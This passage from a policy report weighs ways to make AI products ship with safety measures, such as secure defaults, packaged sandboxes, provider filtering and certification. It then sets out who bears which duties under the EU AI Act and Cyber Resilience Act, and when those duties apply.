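| Certification | The developer must show an assessor or the authorities that the measure exists | Releases take longer and cost more | Standards bodies and assessors |
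| Legal duties | Leaving out the measure can lead to penalties | One rule may fit different products badly | Regulators and courts |

Experience with older software gives some support for secure defaults. The decline of SQL injection that David C describes came with better defaults, and web frameworks such as Django and React apply the same idea to cross-site scripting. They display inserted text as plain text, so a script in it doesn't run unless the developer allows it. ChuanhuChatGPT's developers had switched off such a protection, so a default doesn't prevent every mistake. But a reviewer can search the code more easily for a disabled protection than for one that nobody added.

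These histories don't separate the effect of secure defaults from that of better scanners and training. However, warnings have a poor record as an alternative to defaults. Wang and colleagues cite research on web browsers in which users clicked through more than 90% of warnings about a site's security certificate. A secure default, unlike a warning, still protects people who ignore it.

There is much less evidence for ready-made sandboxes, and it is more recent. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) ran 23 tests on Codex and Claude Code with and without added protection. He then built a coding agent that installs with one command and includes a sandbox, tool restrictions and a scanner for add-on skills. Its adjusted score was 100%, the same as that of the best-protected commercial agent.

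Gore tested only whether each protection worked at a basic level, not whether it would withstand a determined attacker. He also left out filters for malicious content because they slowed the agent too much and were not mature enough. A sandbox is therefore easier to package than a filter, which is a bad sign for safety measures that depend on judging an answer's content. Packaging also creates new dependencies, since Gore's scanner sends its analysis to an outside company.

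Enforcement by the provider avoids most of the six steps, at least for hosted models. Anthropic can block some outputs in real time for every application that uses Claude, including those whose developers have never read its policy. It can't do the same for harm that depends on the application. For example, its filters can't determine whether £500 is a reasonable refund for a particular order.

This remedy also concentrates control with model providers. A security researcher or biologist whose legitimate work triggers Anthropic's filters may have to apply for special access. OpenAI must approve services that give other people direct access to its models, and it forbids developers from using its models' outputs to train substitutes. OpenAI argues that such training can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. That concern is real, but the rule also protects OpenAI from competitors.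 Very strict enforcement could push developers towards open-weight models, where the provider enforces nothing.

Certification and legal duties leave the security work to developers but make neglecting it riskier. Certification requires an agreed standard for what a product must do. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed much of the AI Act, cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Certification is also harder to keep current for software that changes quickly. An assessor who approved OpenClaw's default settings in spring would have approved several that its developers had changed by November.

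### What EU law requires, and of whom

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act divides responsibility mainly between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can therefore be a provider itself. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers that supply the EU market from outside the EU. The Cyber Resilience Act places most of its duties on manufacturers of hardware and software products.

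| Applies from | Who | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models | Give documentation to developers who build on the model; some open-weight models are exempt |
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of systems that interact with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
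| 2 December 2026 | Providers and deployers | Obey new bans on AI-generated sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
| 2 December 2027 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit | Meet the AI Act's high-risk rules, including human oversight and cybersecurity |
| 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers | Meet the rest of the Cyber Resilience Act, including security assessments |
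| 2 August 2028 | The same, for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Meet the high-risk rules |

The bans that began on 2 December are the clearest case of a law that directly addresses a missing safety measure. They cover systems designed to produce the forbidden material, as well as systems that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards when such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. A provider can therefore break the law by leaving out safeguards, even if there is no attacker or CVE. It must also correct misuse that people observe or report. A deployer breaks the law only by using the system to make the forbidden material, so the rule doesn't depend on deployers to notice what the provider left out.

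The high-risk rules spread responsibility more widely. When a supplier's model or tool becomes part of a high-risk system, the supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt. This exemption would cover the open-source version of a framework such as LangChain. It does not apply to general-purpose models, and it is unclear how the publisher of an open-weight model would sign agreements with everyone who downloads it.

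If a developer turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the developer becomes its provider and takes on the legal duties that come with that role. The original provider must help by disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that nobody should convert its system to high-risk use. One sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave the downstream developer with less of the information it needs to meet its duties.

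The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty applies to attacks that have already happened. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. For severe incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month.

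According to TechTarget (2026), these duties also apply to open-source stewards, the organisations that support certain open-source projects, but do not cover routine bugs or flaws patched before anyone exploits them. They probably would not cover a chatbot's harmful advice either. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents could cover some cases of harmful advice, but only for high-risk systems.

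The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) and the AI Act both treat older products more leniently. Most CRA duties apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them later. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) explains that the reporting duty, however, covers products of any age, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. The AI Act similarly exempts most high-risk systems already in use unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. Many products without the required safeguards could therefore legally remain in use for years.

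If the shop built its own agent and had customers in the EU, the AI Act would require it to make sure they knew they were dealing with AI. The refund agent would not normally count as high-risk under that Act. The shop would probably not be a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act because it doesn't sell the software, though a company that sold it an agent platform could be. Data protection law would require the shop to secure customers' details, but neither the AI Act nor the Cyber Resilience Act would make it cap refunds or have a manager approve the large ones.
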